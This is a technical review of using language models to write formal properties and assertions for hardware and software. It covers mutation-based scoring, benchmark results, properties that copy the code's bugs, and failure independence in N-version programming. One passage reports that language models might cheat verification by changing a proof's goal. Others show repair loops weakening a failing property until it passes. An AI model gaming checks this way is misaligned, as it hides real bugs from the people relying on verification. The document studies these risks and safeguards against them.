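Krishnamurthy and colleagues use mutation both to score AI-written properties and to improve them. GPT-5.4 writes SystemVerilog assertions, environment assumptions and any supporting logic for a hardware design. A tool then tests them on 20 mutants per round. If the effective kill rate is below 85%, the surviving mutants go back to the language model, which tries to strengthen the assertions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe 85% as a practical minimum and expect good assertions to do better.

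They tested the method on seven designs, with these best results:

| Design | Best round | Effective kill rate | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UART receiver | 1 | 90.0% | Only changes to delays survive |
| Full UART | 1 | 90.0% | Only changes to delays survive |
| UP8 processor | 1 | 100.0% | No survivors |
| SHA3 | 1 | 100.0% | No survivors |
| VGA display controller | 2 | 90.0% | One round of refinement helped |
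| FFT | 2 | 93.8% | One change in inactive code survives |
| SDRAM controller | 4 | 36.8% | No new kills after changes to timing |

The properties killed 90–100% of the valid mutants in six of the seven designs. The figure for the SDRAM controller was 36.8%, which must be seven of 19 valid mutants, since there were at most 20. Krishnamurthy and colleagues explain that some mutations changed internal timing without causing an observable failure within the proof's search depth, which they list as 500 cycles for this controller.

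Krishnamurthy and colleagues call these mutants "true equivalents", along with changes to delay annotations, which the formal tool ignores, and changes to code that is switched off. The term suits code that is switched off, but a timing fault that appears only after the search stops is a real fault that a deeper search might find. They don't say how many of the SDRAM controller's 12 survivors were missed because the search stopped too early, so weak assertions may account for some of them.

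The high scores are only limited evidence that the refinement loop works. Four designs passed the threshold in the first round, before any mutants had gone back to the language model, so refinement clearly succeeded only on the VGA controller and the FFT. GPT-5.4 also had access to the code when it wrote the first assertions, which makes it easier to write assertions that detect changes to that code.

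### AssertLLM2: broad coverage and few bugs caught

Language models did much worse on a larger collection of designs. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 83 open-source hardware designs, including processors, encryption units and memory controllers. Each design has at least 200 lines of code, and the average is 2,888. A language model helped turn the original documents into specifications with a common structure, and human experts checked these against the originals.

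In the main test, called bug prevention, the language model generates assertions from the written specification alone. A formal tool keeps the assertions it can prove on a correct version of the design, then checks them on 20 mutants of that design. The mutants affect signals connected with the specification, and an equivalence checker has removed any that behave like the original. The bug-kill ratio is the share of mutants on which at least one assertion fails.

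Wu and colleagues ran six models three times on each design. The table shows the average for a single run, and the last column shows the kill ratio for the combined assertions from all three runs.

| Model | Proven / syntactically valid assertions | Cone-of-influence coverage | Proof coverage | Bugs killed, one run | Bugs killed, three runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 / 38 | 65.65% | 23.30% | 11.69% | 16.31% |
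| GPT-5.2 | 22 / 30 | 61.69% | 22.46% | 10.19% | 14.87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 / 20 | 62.47% | 20.19% | 9.76% | 18.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 / 22 | 58.70% | 16.75% | 9.20% | 15.32% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 8 / 18 | 54.88% | 12.77% | 6.82% | 12.18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 / 13 | 37.27% | 9.09% | 5.08% | 8.04% |

Claude's assertions were connected to almost two thirds of the logic, but their proofs needed less than a quarter of it. They caught only about two of the 20 bugs in a typical design. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of assertions that could be proven, at 73% compared with 55% for Claude, but Claude caught slightly more bugs.

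Combining three runs nearly doubled Gemini's kill ratio and moved it from third place to first, but its cone-of-influence coverage rose only from 62.47% to 66.89%. Separate attempts by the same model can therefore catch different bugs in much the same logic. Wu and colleagues write that the combined kill ratios peak in the high twenties, but the highest figure in their table is 18.51%.

The measures were also only loosely related in individual designs. On PRESENT, a small encryption unit, Claude's assertions had nearly full coverage of both kinds but caught only a moderate share of the bugs. On the coprocessor xgate, proof coverage was low, yet the assertions still caught a fair number. Coverage also depended on the quality of the written specification. When Claude received the original document for a unit that computes trigonometric functions instead of the edited version, cone-of-influence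 coverage fell from 75.57% to 37.17% and proof coverage from 11.17% to 5.80%.

Several differences may explain why these kill ratios are lower than the 90–100% that Krishnamurthy and colleagues achieved. Their language model was given the code and could revise its assertions after a poor first round, and they tested only seven designs. The two teams also generated mutants differently. Wu and colleagues used older models, so current ones might do better on the same test. Their setting is still closer to what independent checking requires, because the assertions come from the written specification alone.

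*AssertGen* reports a higher score on one design, an I²C bus controller, where its assertions detected 31.14% of the mutants and those of two earlier systems each detected less than 2%. The paper argues that assertions don't need a high detection rate, because engineers usually write them for a few important behaviours. This argument is reasonable when simulation and other checks cover the rest of the design, but weaker if the assertions are the main reason to trust AI-written code.

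A mutation score also depends on which faults are injected. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* that artificial or easily detected mutants can inflate the score, and that realistic faults are difficult to generate in large numbers. AssertLLM2's mutants are mostly small local edits, such as a swapped operator or a deleted branch. A low kill ratio on these mutants suggests that the assertions are weak, but assertions with a high ratio could still miss a misunderstood protocol.

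### Showing the model the faulty code

AssertLLM2's second test, called bug hunting, is closer to the situation of a team whose existing code may be wrong. The language model receives the written specification and a version of the design that contains five bugs, and its score is the share of those bugs that its assertions catch. Wu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 12 designs and compared the results with two reference settings in which Claude received the correct code.

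On PRESENT and the FFT processor, Claude caught more bugs when it saw the faulty code than when it saw the correct code. Wu and colleagues suggest that contradictions between the code and the written specification helped it find the faults. The faulty code made the results substantially worse on the larger designs, openMSP430 and xgate. Wu and colleagues think the bugs were harder to locate there, and that Claude sometimes followed the code's wrong behaviour instead of the specification. Each design had only five bugs, so one bug changes a run's score by 20 percentage points, and the results for single designs are uncertain.

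The scoring also depends on a correct design, which a real project lacks. AssertLLM2 checks every assertion on that design before scoring and removes those that fail, including any that describe one of the bugs. A team that has only the faulty code would see those same bug-describing assertions pass.

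## Properties that repeat the code's mistakes

A language model given only the starving arbiter's code could reasonably write the three properties that killed all four of the original mutants: G ¬(g0 ∧ g1), G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → X g1) and G(r0 → X g0). The last property requires a grant to client 0 one step after each of its requests.

None of the three properties is vacuous. In G(r0 → X g0), for example, replacing X g0 with false gives G ¬r0, and replacing r0 with true gives G X g0. The arbiter violates both. A refinement loop like that of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, which rejects vacuous assertions and assertions that miss too many mutants, would therefore accept all three.

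But G(r0 → X g0) and the ban on simultaneous grants together force the arbiter to give client 0 priority, so client 1 starves if client 0 requests at every step. No arbiter can satisfy these two properties and also G(r1 → F g1), which comes from the requirement.

The properties also reject a correct arbiter. This one takes turns when both clients keep asking:

- next g0 = r0 ∧ ¬(r1 ∧ g0)
- next g1 = r1 ∧ (¬r0 ∨ g0)

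Assume that client 1 keeps requesting until it has a grant. The two designs then give these results:

| Property | Source | Starving arbiter | Arbiter that takes turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(g0 ∧ g1) | code and requirement | passes | passes |
| G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → X g1) | code | passes | passes |
| G(r0 → X g0) | code | passes | fails |
| G(r1 → F g1) | requirement | fails | passes |

If a mutation tool produced the arbiter that takes turns, the tool would treat it as a faulty copy, and killing it would raise the score. Properties that copy the code get the best possible score. For example, G(X g0 ↔ r0) and G(X g1 ↔ (r1 ∧ ¬r0)), where ↔ means "if and only if", kill every mutant of the arbiter's two equations that behaves differently from the original. Mutation scores and coverage therefore measure how closely the properties fit the code, which indicates fit to the requirement only if the code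 is right.

Research on AI-written tests has found the same limit. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that when a language model generates tests from bug-free code, their coverage can correlate moderately, and on some metrics strongly, with their ability to detect bugs. For tests generated from buggy code, the study warns that coverage does not necessarily indicate whether they will detect the bug. In one example, the test generated from the buggy code asserted the opposite of the one generated from the correct code.

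### Reading the property off the code

The simplest way for an error to enter a property is for the language model to treat the code as the requirement. Mali and Karfa tried this on a four-bit adder. It consists of full adders, each of which adds two bits, A and B, and an incoming carry, C. The outgoing carry should be 1 when at least two of the three inputs are 1:

- correct carry: (A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ C)
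- faulty carry: (A ∧ B) ∨ ((B ∧ C) ∧ (A ∧ C))

The last part of the faulty formula can be 1 only if A and B are both 1, so the whole formula reduces to A ∧ B. It is wrong for two of the eight inputs, those where C is 1 and exactly one of A and B is 1. The four-bit adder therefore loses carries and computes 1 + 3 as 0. Without an incoming carry, 92 of the 256 additions are wrong.

A property that copies this formula, such as "the carry is 1 if and only if A and B are both 1", passes on the faulty adder and fails on a correct one. Mali and Karfa had a language model generate 14 assertions from the faulty code, then checked them on the correct design with JasperGold, which proved only five. The other nine may not all have copied the faulty carry, since generated assertions also fail for other reasons. Mali and Karfa didn't compare these assertions with ones generated from correct code, and they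 don't say how many of the 14 passed on the faulty adder, so the experiment illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it. They advise using the code for signal names and similar details, but never as a source of the behaviour that an assertion requires.

*FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a larger program, a C compiler that Anthropic produced with Claude Code. One of the compiler's functions checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't start with one of 16 listed characters. The list is incomplete, so the function rejects the keyword "nullptr".

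When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function alone, it included the faulty rule that the function must reject every word starting with a character outside the list, which the compiler satisfies. A specification based on the function's callers requires it to recognise the standard keywords from C89 to C23, which exposes the bug. Both specifications are in ordinary language, and a language model, not a prover, checks the code against them. The example still shows why copying mistakes is hard to avoid. Within the function, the list of characters could easily look deliberate, and only information from elsewhere reveals that it is wrong.

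Properties derived from a program's behaviour instead of its text can still repeat its mistakes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) points out that a bug can appear in recorded executions, and then in the specifications inferred from them.

Studies of tests give a rough idea of the effect's size. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) found that a language model was worse at recognising correct assertions when the accompanying code was buggy. In one case it rejected an assertion because the method was "expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a later study in which generating tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults the tests detected from 25% to about 14%.

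But faulty code can help if the language model has something to compare it with. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) cites one study in which including faulty code made the generated assertions less accurate, and another in which faulty code together with a task description or correct code improved fault detection. The mixed results of AssertLLM2's bug-hunting test fit this pattern.

### One misreading behind both

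A language model can also repeat an error in a property without seeing the code. Suppose the arbiter's written requirements include the sentence "Client 0 has priority." This could mean that client 0 goes first when both clients start requesting access at the same time, or that client 0 gets access whenever it requests it. If the first meaning is intended but a model adopts the second, it may write the code next g1 = r1 ∧ ¬r0 in one session and the property G(r0 → X g0) in another. The property then agrees with the code because both follow the same misreading.

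Dubray's audit of the restaurant till found a real case of this. The payment code and the emulator used to check it relied on the same misreading of the payment company's format.

An unclear requirement can also produce properties that are weak rather than wrong. Mali and Karfa had a language model rewrite the adder's specification in two versions, one moderately ambiguous and one highly ambiguous. The first yielded 15 assertions and the second eight. All of them passed, but formal coverage was only 15.91% for the first version and 7.50% for the second.

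### Contracts for 903 wrong programs

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, provides the most detailed measurement of properties that repeat the code's mistakes. It covers contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for C functions rather than temporal logic. The benchmark contains 1,403 human-written solutions to 500 programming-contest problems; 500 of the solutions are correct and 903 give wrong answers. Three language models wrote contracts for these programs, along with loop invariants and other statements needed for the proof, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that each program satisfied its contract.

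On the correct programs, the researchers varied what the language models could see. The table gives the share of programs that Frama-C verified:

| Model | Requirement and code | Requirement and function signature | Code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 8.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 10.4% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 9.2% | 16.8% |

A function signature gives only the function's name and the types of its inputs and result. Hiding the rest of the code cut the success rate by roughly half or more, largely because proving a loop correct requires details found only in the code. No program with nested loops passed with the signature alone.

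The language models did best when they saw only the code, and one example suggests why this is not a good sign. A function calculates the number of cells in a diamond of order n. The requirement defines each diamond by adding a ring of cells to the previous one, while the code returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition "the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1", which Frama-C proved at once. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it wrote a recursive definition closer to the text, and Frama-C could not complete the proof. The contract that passed merely repeats the return statement, so if the code had returned 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, a contract written the same way would have passed too.

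The language models received the requirement and the code for each of the 903 wrong programs, but were not told that the code was wrong. A contract that states the requirement should fail verification against this code.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with valid syntax | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Proof fails, contract judged faithful | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Proof fails, contract judged wrong | 103 | 156 | 109 |
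| Proof succeeds, contract misled | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Proof succeeds, contract weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Not classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Faithful contracts as a share of all 903 programs | 24.6% | 26.0% | 24.3% |

Misled contracts outnumbered weak ones for all three models, by 111 to 74 in total. Only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a faithful contract. GPT-5.5 produced far more contracts with valid syntax than the other two models, but hardly any more that were faithful.

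A pass is stronger evidence of correctness for some models' contracts than for others'. When given the requirement and the code, GPT-5.5 wrote contracts that passed for 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones, so a pass was about seven times as likely if the program was correct. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 15.6% and 7.6%. For GPT-5.4-mini, they were 14.6% and 9.2%, which makes a pass very weak evidence that the program is correct.

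The low pass rates for wrong programs are also due in large part to the difficulty of proving anything about loops. Of the 193 wrong programs without loops, 9% passed with GPT-5.5's contracts, 24% with DeepSeek's and 33% with GPT-5.4-mini's. Of the 710 with loops, only 2–3% passed, but few correct programs with loops passed either. Better proof automation would verify more correct programs, but it could also cause more wrong ones to pass unless the contracts improved too.

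The labels are approximate. To assign them, Wang, Chen and colleagues ran each wrong program on up to 40 test cases while a tool checked the contract. They called a verified contract weak if it accepted at least 60% of the runs with wrong results and rejected at most 10% of the runs with right results, and misled otherwise. This rule is hard to reconcile with what "misled" means. A postcondition that exactly describes a wrong program will accept every run of it, so the published rule would label the contract weak.

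The labels that people assigned by hand, to 50 contracts per model, are more reliable. Misled contracts were again more common than weak ones, with 14 misled and 11 weak for GPT-5.4-mini, 19 and six for GPT-5.5, and 15 and 10 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rule agreed moderately with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance).

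The figure of a quarter could be too high or too low. The rule for faithful contracts doesn't require them to accept correct results, so a contract that rejected everything could qualify. GPT-5.5 often wrote contracts too complex for the tool to classify, and some of its 303 unclassified contracts may be faithful.

Other features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about AI-written code. People wrote the programs, so the results show how a language model responds to someone else's mistakes, not to its own. The researchers also switched off the models' thinking mode, and leaving it on might have helped the models notice contradictions between the requirement and the code. Finally, the models always saw the code of the wrong programs, so the study doesn't measure how many misled contracts came from seeing it.

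The study also tested HoarePrompt, which uses a structured prompt to have a language model reason about a program in ordinary language and then judge whether it meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct programs and its accuracy on wrong ones, was 91%. The published figure for GPT-5.5's formal contracts is 26%, but it counts a wrong program as correctly judged only if the proof failed and the contract was faithful. Based only on whether the proofs passed, the figure is about 61%, which is better than chance but far below HoarePrompt's.

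### Editing the property after a failed proof

Repair is the third way an error can get into a property. Suppose a language model first writes G(r1 → F g1) for the arbiter, and the model checker returns the counterexample in which both clients request forever. A loop that can edit only the property might change it to G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → F g1), "if client 1 makes a request and client 0 does not, client 1 eventually has a grant". The new property passes non-vacuously and kills the mutant that never gives client 1 a grant, but it no longer covers the only case in which the arbiter was wrong.

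Zheng and colleagues use the term assertion repair for correcting the property instead of the hardware code. *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) describes a system that does the same for contracts in Move, a language for blockchain programs. If the Move Prover finds a counterexample, runs out of time or reports a compilation error, the system returns the diagnostics to the agents that write the specification's clauses to generate new ones. This is a sensible way to fix bad clauses when the code is right, but when the code is wrong, a counterexample may be the first sign of the bug, and the agents respond to it by rewriting the specification.

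Repairing the property is often right. In *Formalizing and validating properties in Asmeta with Large Language Models*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues (2026) propose an assistant that writes temporal-logic properties for models in the Asmeta framework. In one example, a clock with hours, minutes and seconds, they asked ChatGPT to express the requirement that when the minutes reach 59, they are 0 in the next state. It returned AG(min = 59 → AX min = 0), where A means "on every path".

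The formula matches the request, but it is false for their clock. The minutes change only when the seconds have also reached 59, so a reading of 59 minutes lasts for many steps. In the proposed workflow, the language model receives the model checker's output so that it can correct the formula. Bombarda and colleagues introduce this step to deal with syntax errors, but a counterexample from the clock could also lead to a good correction. Here the request was wrong, not the clock. The model checker would have reported the same kind of failure if the clock had been wrong, so deciding which to change requires knowledge of the requirement.

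Wang, Chen and colleagues measured what repair does to contracts for wrong code. In their method, a language model first works out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It then sees the code and writes a full contract, which it can revise for up to three rounds using Frama-C's output. A language model acting as judge can end the process even if the proof fails, provided it considers the contract faithful. The number of faithful contracts for the 903 wrong programs changed as follows:

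| Model | Single prompt | Two stages, no repair | Two stages with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 220 | 291 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 256 | 251 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 219 | 204 | 257 |

Repair helped two of the models and slightly hurt GPT-5.5, whose rate peaked after the first round and then fell. The gains came from fixing syntax. Among contracts with valid syntax, repair lowered the faithful share for all three models, including from 35.2% to 29.7% for GPT-5.5. The rates of misled and weak contracts did not fall consistently. But on the correct programs, repair raised the number of verified contracts across the three models from 248 to 364 out of 1,500. A failed proof is useful for editing a contract when the code is known to be right. Otherwise, either the contract or the code could have caused the failure.

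Mali and Karfa support using repair loops for hardware assertions. On the serial interface mentioned earlier, 38.8% of SANGAM's assertions were proven, compared with 11–12% for AssertLLM and AssertionForge. They credit SANGAM's loop for the difference.

*SANGAM* (Gupta, Mali and Karfa, 2025), however, describes a loop that does not use counterexamples. JasperGold returns only syntax errors, and a second language model reviews the assertions against the written specification. The higher share of proven assertions is therefore not evidence that the loop adapted them to the code. It is not clear evidence that the loop helps either, because SANGAM also searches through several versions of the assertions for each signal, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that search from the effect of repair.

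Mali and Karfa recommend that future tools also send counterexamples back to the language model. This conflicts with their advice to keep the code's behaviour out of the assertions, because a counterexample records that behaviour. Assertions are usually judged by whether they hold on the existing code, which would not reveal any resulting errors. Gupta and colleagues, for example, report 152 correct assertions for an I²C controller after formally verifying them on the existing code. If that code had a bug, an assertion that described the bug would also pass.

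Some verification systems look for further evidence before they change a property. Cheng and colleagues report that Specula revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems it examined, but it also tried to reproduce violations on the real code. The hardest case was the link manager of SONiC, a network operating system. Specula's first invariant required that a link's two gateways never be on standby at the same time. Model checking produced four counterexamples, each showing a different situation in which both gateways could legitimately be on standby, such as a handover between them. Specula revised the invariant after each counterexample, and the last revision was correct.

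In such a case, one of the "legitimate" situations may really be a bug. Reproducing a violation shows that the real system can behave that way, but not whether it should. If the evidence for an exception comes from the code itself, the revised invariant may allow the bug.

A loop can also repair the design and keep the requirement fixed. In another case study by Dolog and colleagues, a conveyor belt should push black boxes off and carry red ones to the end. UPPAAL found that a black box could reach the end because a single timer restarted whenever another black box arrived. Claude gave each box its own timer in the model and left the sorting rule alone. The final property still states only that every box is in the right place whenever the system comes to rest. The stronger claim that every box is eventually sorted fails, which Dolog and colleagues attribute to a guard condition in the model.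 They also advise trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. This is a good check for empty properties, but G(r0 → X g0) would pass it too.

When a trusted specification exists before the code, a tool can forbid changes to it. Bursuc and colleagues note this safeguard and list changing the goal of the proof among the ways language models might cheat in their benchmark. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) extracts the specification from each submitted program and compares it with the original to detect any clause the model has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added. Neither safeguard helps if the specification was wrong from the start, as it may be when one system writes both the specification and the code.

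### Correct properties from faulty code

A model that reads faulty code does not always write properties that repeat the fault. Orenes-Vera, Martonosi and Wentzlaff (2023), in *Using LLMs to Facilitate Formal Verification of RTL*, gave GPT-4 hardware code without a written specification and asked for SystemVerilog assertions. Their tool, AutoSVA2, exposed a bug in the open-source CVA6 processor that an earlier version of the tool had missed.

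The bug was in the page-table walker, which looks up where data is stored in memory. One of its states, WAIT_RVALID, waits for data to arrive. In temporal logic, the assertion that exposed the bug is:

G((state = WAIT_RVALID ∧ ¬data_valid) → X(state = WAIT_RVALID))

The assertion means that if the unit is waiting and the data has not arrived, the unit keeps waiting. It failed on the faulty code. After the researchers applied the official fix, the verifier proved the assertion within seconds.

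GPT-4 could write this assertion because it drew on what it had learned from other hardware designs as well as on the code. A state name that begins with "WAIT" suggests what the unit should do there. Similarly, a language model that recognises the arbiter as an arbiter might write G(r1 → F g1) without seeing the requirement. Chance also plays a part, because GPT-4 wrote slightly different assertions on each attempt. Orenes-Vera and colleagues observe that this variation can produce correct assertions for faulty code as well as wrong assertions for correct code.

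Names may not matter much, though. In one small test, renaming a queue module to "multiplier" hardly changed the quality of GPT-4's assertions. That single result doesn't establish how much the model relied on names in the processor.

The CVA6 result shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. The researchers already knew about the bug, because the processor's developers had recently fixed it. They told GPT-4 to write assertions about when state machines change or keep their state. After three batches and half an hour of checking, they had one failing assertion that could have exposed the bug with some refinement. GPT-4 didn't produce the right one without their help until the sixth batch, by which time they had 80 assertions. They also warn that assertions "may have the same bug as the RTL" (the hardware code), and that an engineer must therefore check passing assertions as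 well as failing ones.

Human checkers also make mistakes. In a second experiment, GPT-4 wrote a queue and assertions for it, and the engineers corrected the assertions. One valid assertion exposed a bug in the first version of the queue. Another kept failing after they fixed the code, and they found that they had introduced a mistake into that assertion themselves.

The CVA6 assertion was useful because it failed. A loop that rewrote every failing assertion until it passed would have destroyed the evidence of the bug, and so would a tool that kept only proven assertions. Even if a language model writes some correct properties for faulty code and some that repeat the code's mistakes, keeping only the properties that pass on that code favours those that repeat its mistakes.

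Newer systems also find bugs when they derive specifications from faulty code, but they draw on other sources too. FM-Agent derives each function's specification from its implementation, the code that calls it and general knowledge such as the C standard. Ding and colleagues report that it found 522 new bugs in AI-written systems of up to 143,000 lines that the developers had already tested. The tool reports a bug only after a test has triggered it, so the number is solid evidence that specifications can contradict the code they partly come from. It does not measure how many bugs the specifications copied.

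In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with SystemVerilog assertions. They inserted 564 bugs into four open-source hardware designs and kept the 68 that changed the designs' behaviour during the existing tests without making any test fail. A language model compared recordings of the signals with the documentation, without seeing the code. Another wrote assertions from the documentation and a short excerpt of the faulty code. The comparison detected the effects of 55 bugs. For 41 of them, the system produced an assertion that failed on the faulty design and passed non-vacuously on the original.

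The system's main safeguard is a rule that the required behaviour must come from the documentation. The code supplies signal names, their connections and "enabling conditions", which limit when a requirement applies. The prompt also asks which behaviour fails to match the documentation. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues avoided asking whether the observed behaviour is allowed, because that question can lead the language model to look for a reading of the documentation that permits the behaviour.

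Enabling conditions can still let an error through. Adding ¬r0 to G(r1 → F g1) turns it into G((r1 ∧ ¬r0) → F g1), which the starving arbiter satisfies. The system accepts such a condition only if it does not contradict the documentation, and it records the reason. Rejecting ¬r0 would depend on the language model noticing that "every request" includes those client 1 makes while client 0 is also requesting.

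## Shared errors and the value of independence

A verifier accepts wrong code only if the code departs from the requirement and the properties fail to exclude it. As a probability:

P(wrong code is accepted) = P(code is wrong) × P(properties accept it, given that it is wrong)

If one program in ten is wrong and the properties accept 5% of the wrong ones, then 0.5% of all programs are wrong but accepted. If the properties instead accept half of the wrong programs, that figure rises to 5%, even though the share of wrong programs is the same.

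Vacuous and weak properties make verification more likely to miss a mistake in the code, whoever writes them. A property that states the wrong requirement does so only when its error matches the code's. The errors are independent if a mistake in the code doesn't change the chance of a matching mistake in the properties. An engineer can then estimate the chance of both mistakes by multiplying their separate rates. If a mistake in the code makes a matching one more likely, that estimate is too low.

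Hiding the code from whoever writes the properties prevents copying. But two authors can still make the same mistake if they both find the same part of the requirement hard.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the size of this effect for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the majority output becomes the result. Their model uses a function θ(x), the share of a population of programmers whose programs fail on input x.

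The same reasoning applies to code and properties if x stands for one demand in the requirement and θ(x) for the chance that an author gets it wrong. Leaving the demand out of the properties counts as getting it wrong.

1. On a given item x, two authors who work separately each err with probability θ(x). Both err with probability θ(x)².
2. Averaged over all items, one author errs with probability E[θ], and both err with probability E[θ²].
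3. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore P(both err) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The term E[θ]² is the product of the two error rates. The variance is added to this product, and it is positive whenever some items that occur in practice are harder than others. In that case, even authors who have never met will both get the same item wrong more often than the product predicts.

Suppose 90% of the items are easy and 10% are hard:

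| Items | Share | θ | Contribution to E[θ] | Contribution to E[θ²] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.00009 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| All | 100% | | 0.059 | 0.0251 |

If the errors were unrelated, both authors would err on 0.059², or 0.0035, of the items. The true figure is 0.0251, seven times as high. When the code's author errs on an item, the chance that the properties' author also errs on it is 0.0251/0.059, or 43%, instead of 5.9%.

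Almost all the joint errors come from the hard items. Halving θ on the easy items would change the total by less than 1%, while reducing θ on the hard items from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower the total to 0.0011. Clarifying one ambiguous sentence, such as "Client 0 has priority" in the arbiter's requirements, may therefore prevent more joint errors than making both authors better overall.

The formula also assumes that the two authors are drawn separately from the population. Two sessions of one language model don't meet this assumption, because the model may tend to make the same errors in both. In an extreme case, half of all models always get the hard items wrong and the other half never do, so θ is 0.5 on those items, while 1% of models always get the easy items wrong. Two models picked at random then both err on 0.0251 of the items, as before. Two sessions of the same model both err on 0.059,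 the same rate as a single session, so the second session adds no protection. Real models vary between attempts, so their rate falls somewhere between these figures.

Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to authors who use different methods. Each author has a separate function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the probability that both err is E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). The covariance can be small, or negative if each author finds easy what the other finds hard. Suppose the second author in the example also struggles with 10% of the items, but not the same ones. The probability that both err is then 0.0011, compared with 0.0035 if their errors were unrelated. In theory, it therefore helps to choose authors with different weaknesses as well as to keep them apart.

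These figures are upper limits on the chance that the verifier accepts an error, because two mistakes about the same item can contradict each other. Suppose the code starves client 1, and the person writing the properties wrongly believes that client 1 should always go first and writes G(r1 → X g1). This property fails on the starving arbiter when both clients make requests, and the counterexample gives an engineer a reason to check both the code and the property against the requirement. The verifier accepts the error only if the properties permit it, either because they omit the requirement that the code violates or because they contain a compatible mistake, such as G(r0 → X g0). The chance of accepting an error therefore depends on how often two authors choose the same wrong answer, as well as how often they both go wrong.

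### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

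The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each received 15 sample inputs with the expected outputs, and each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran the finished programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 output values with those of a separate reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failure at the 99% confidence level.

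Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification, which earlier use had already helped to debug.

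The result caused a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, that students had written them through an informal process, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of programs shared an identical fault among the 82 removed before acceptance.

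In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quoted these objections and answered that the rival experiment had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also argued that the rival experiment's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A later NASA study, which used a development method close to the critics' own, ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

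Knight and Leveson found that extra versions greatly reduced failures, with the average failure rate falling from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. If the failures had been unrelated, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001. They also thought it likely that people who construct tests make the same mistakes as programmers. In another study, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures.

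### The same program by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The researchers gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million random inputs.

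| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were unrelated | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' programs failed less often on average, but their failures still coincided far more often than by chance. The ratio of 429 observed coincidences to 115 expected understates the dependence, because one program with 10,469 failures raises the expected number. Within single programming languages, coincident failures were 17.5 to 155 times as frequent as expected.

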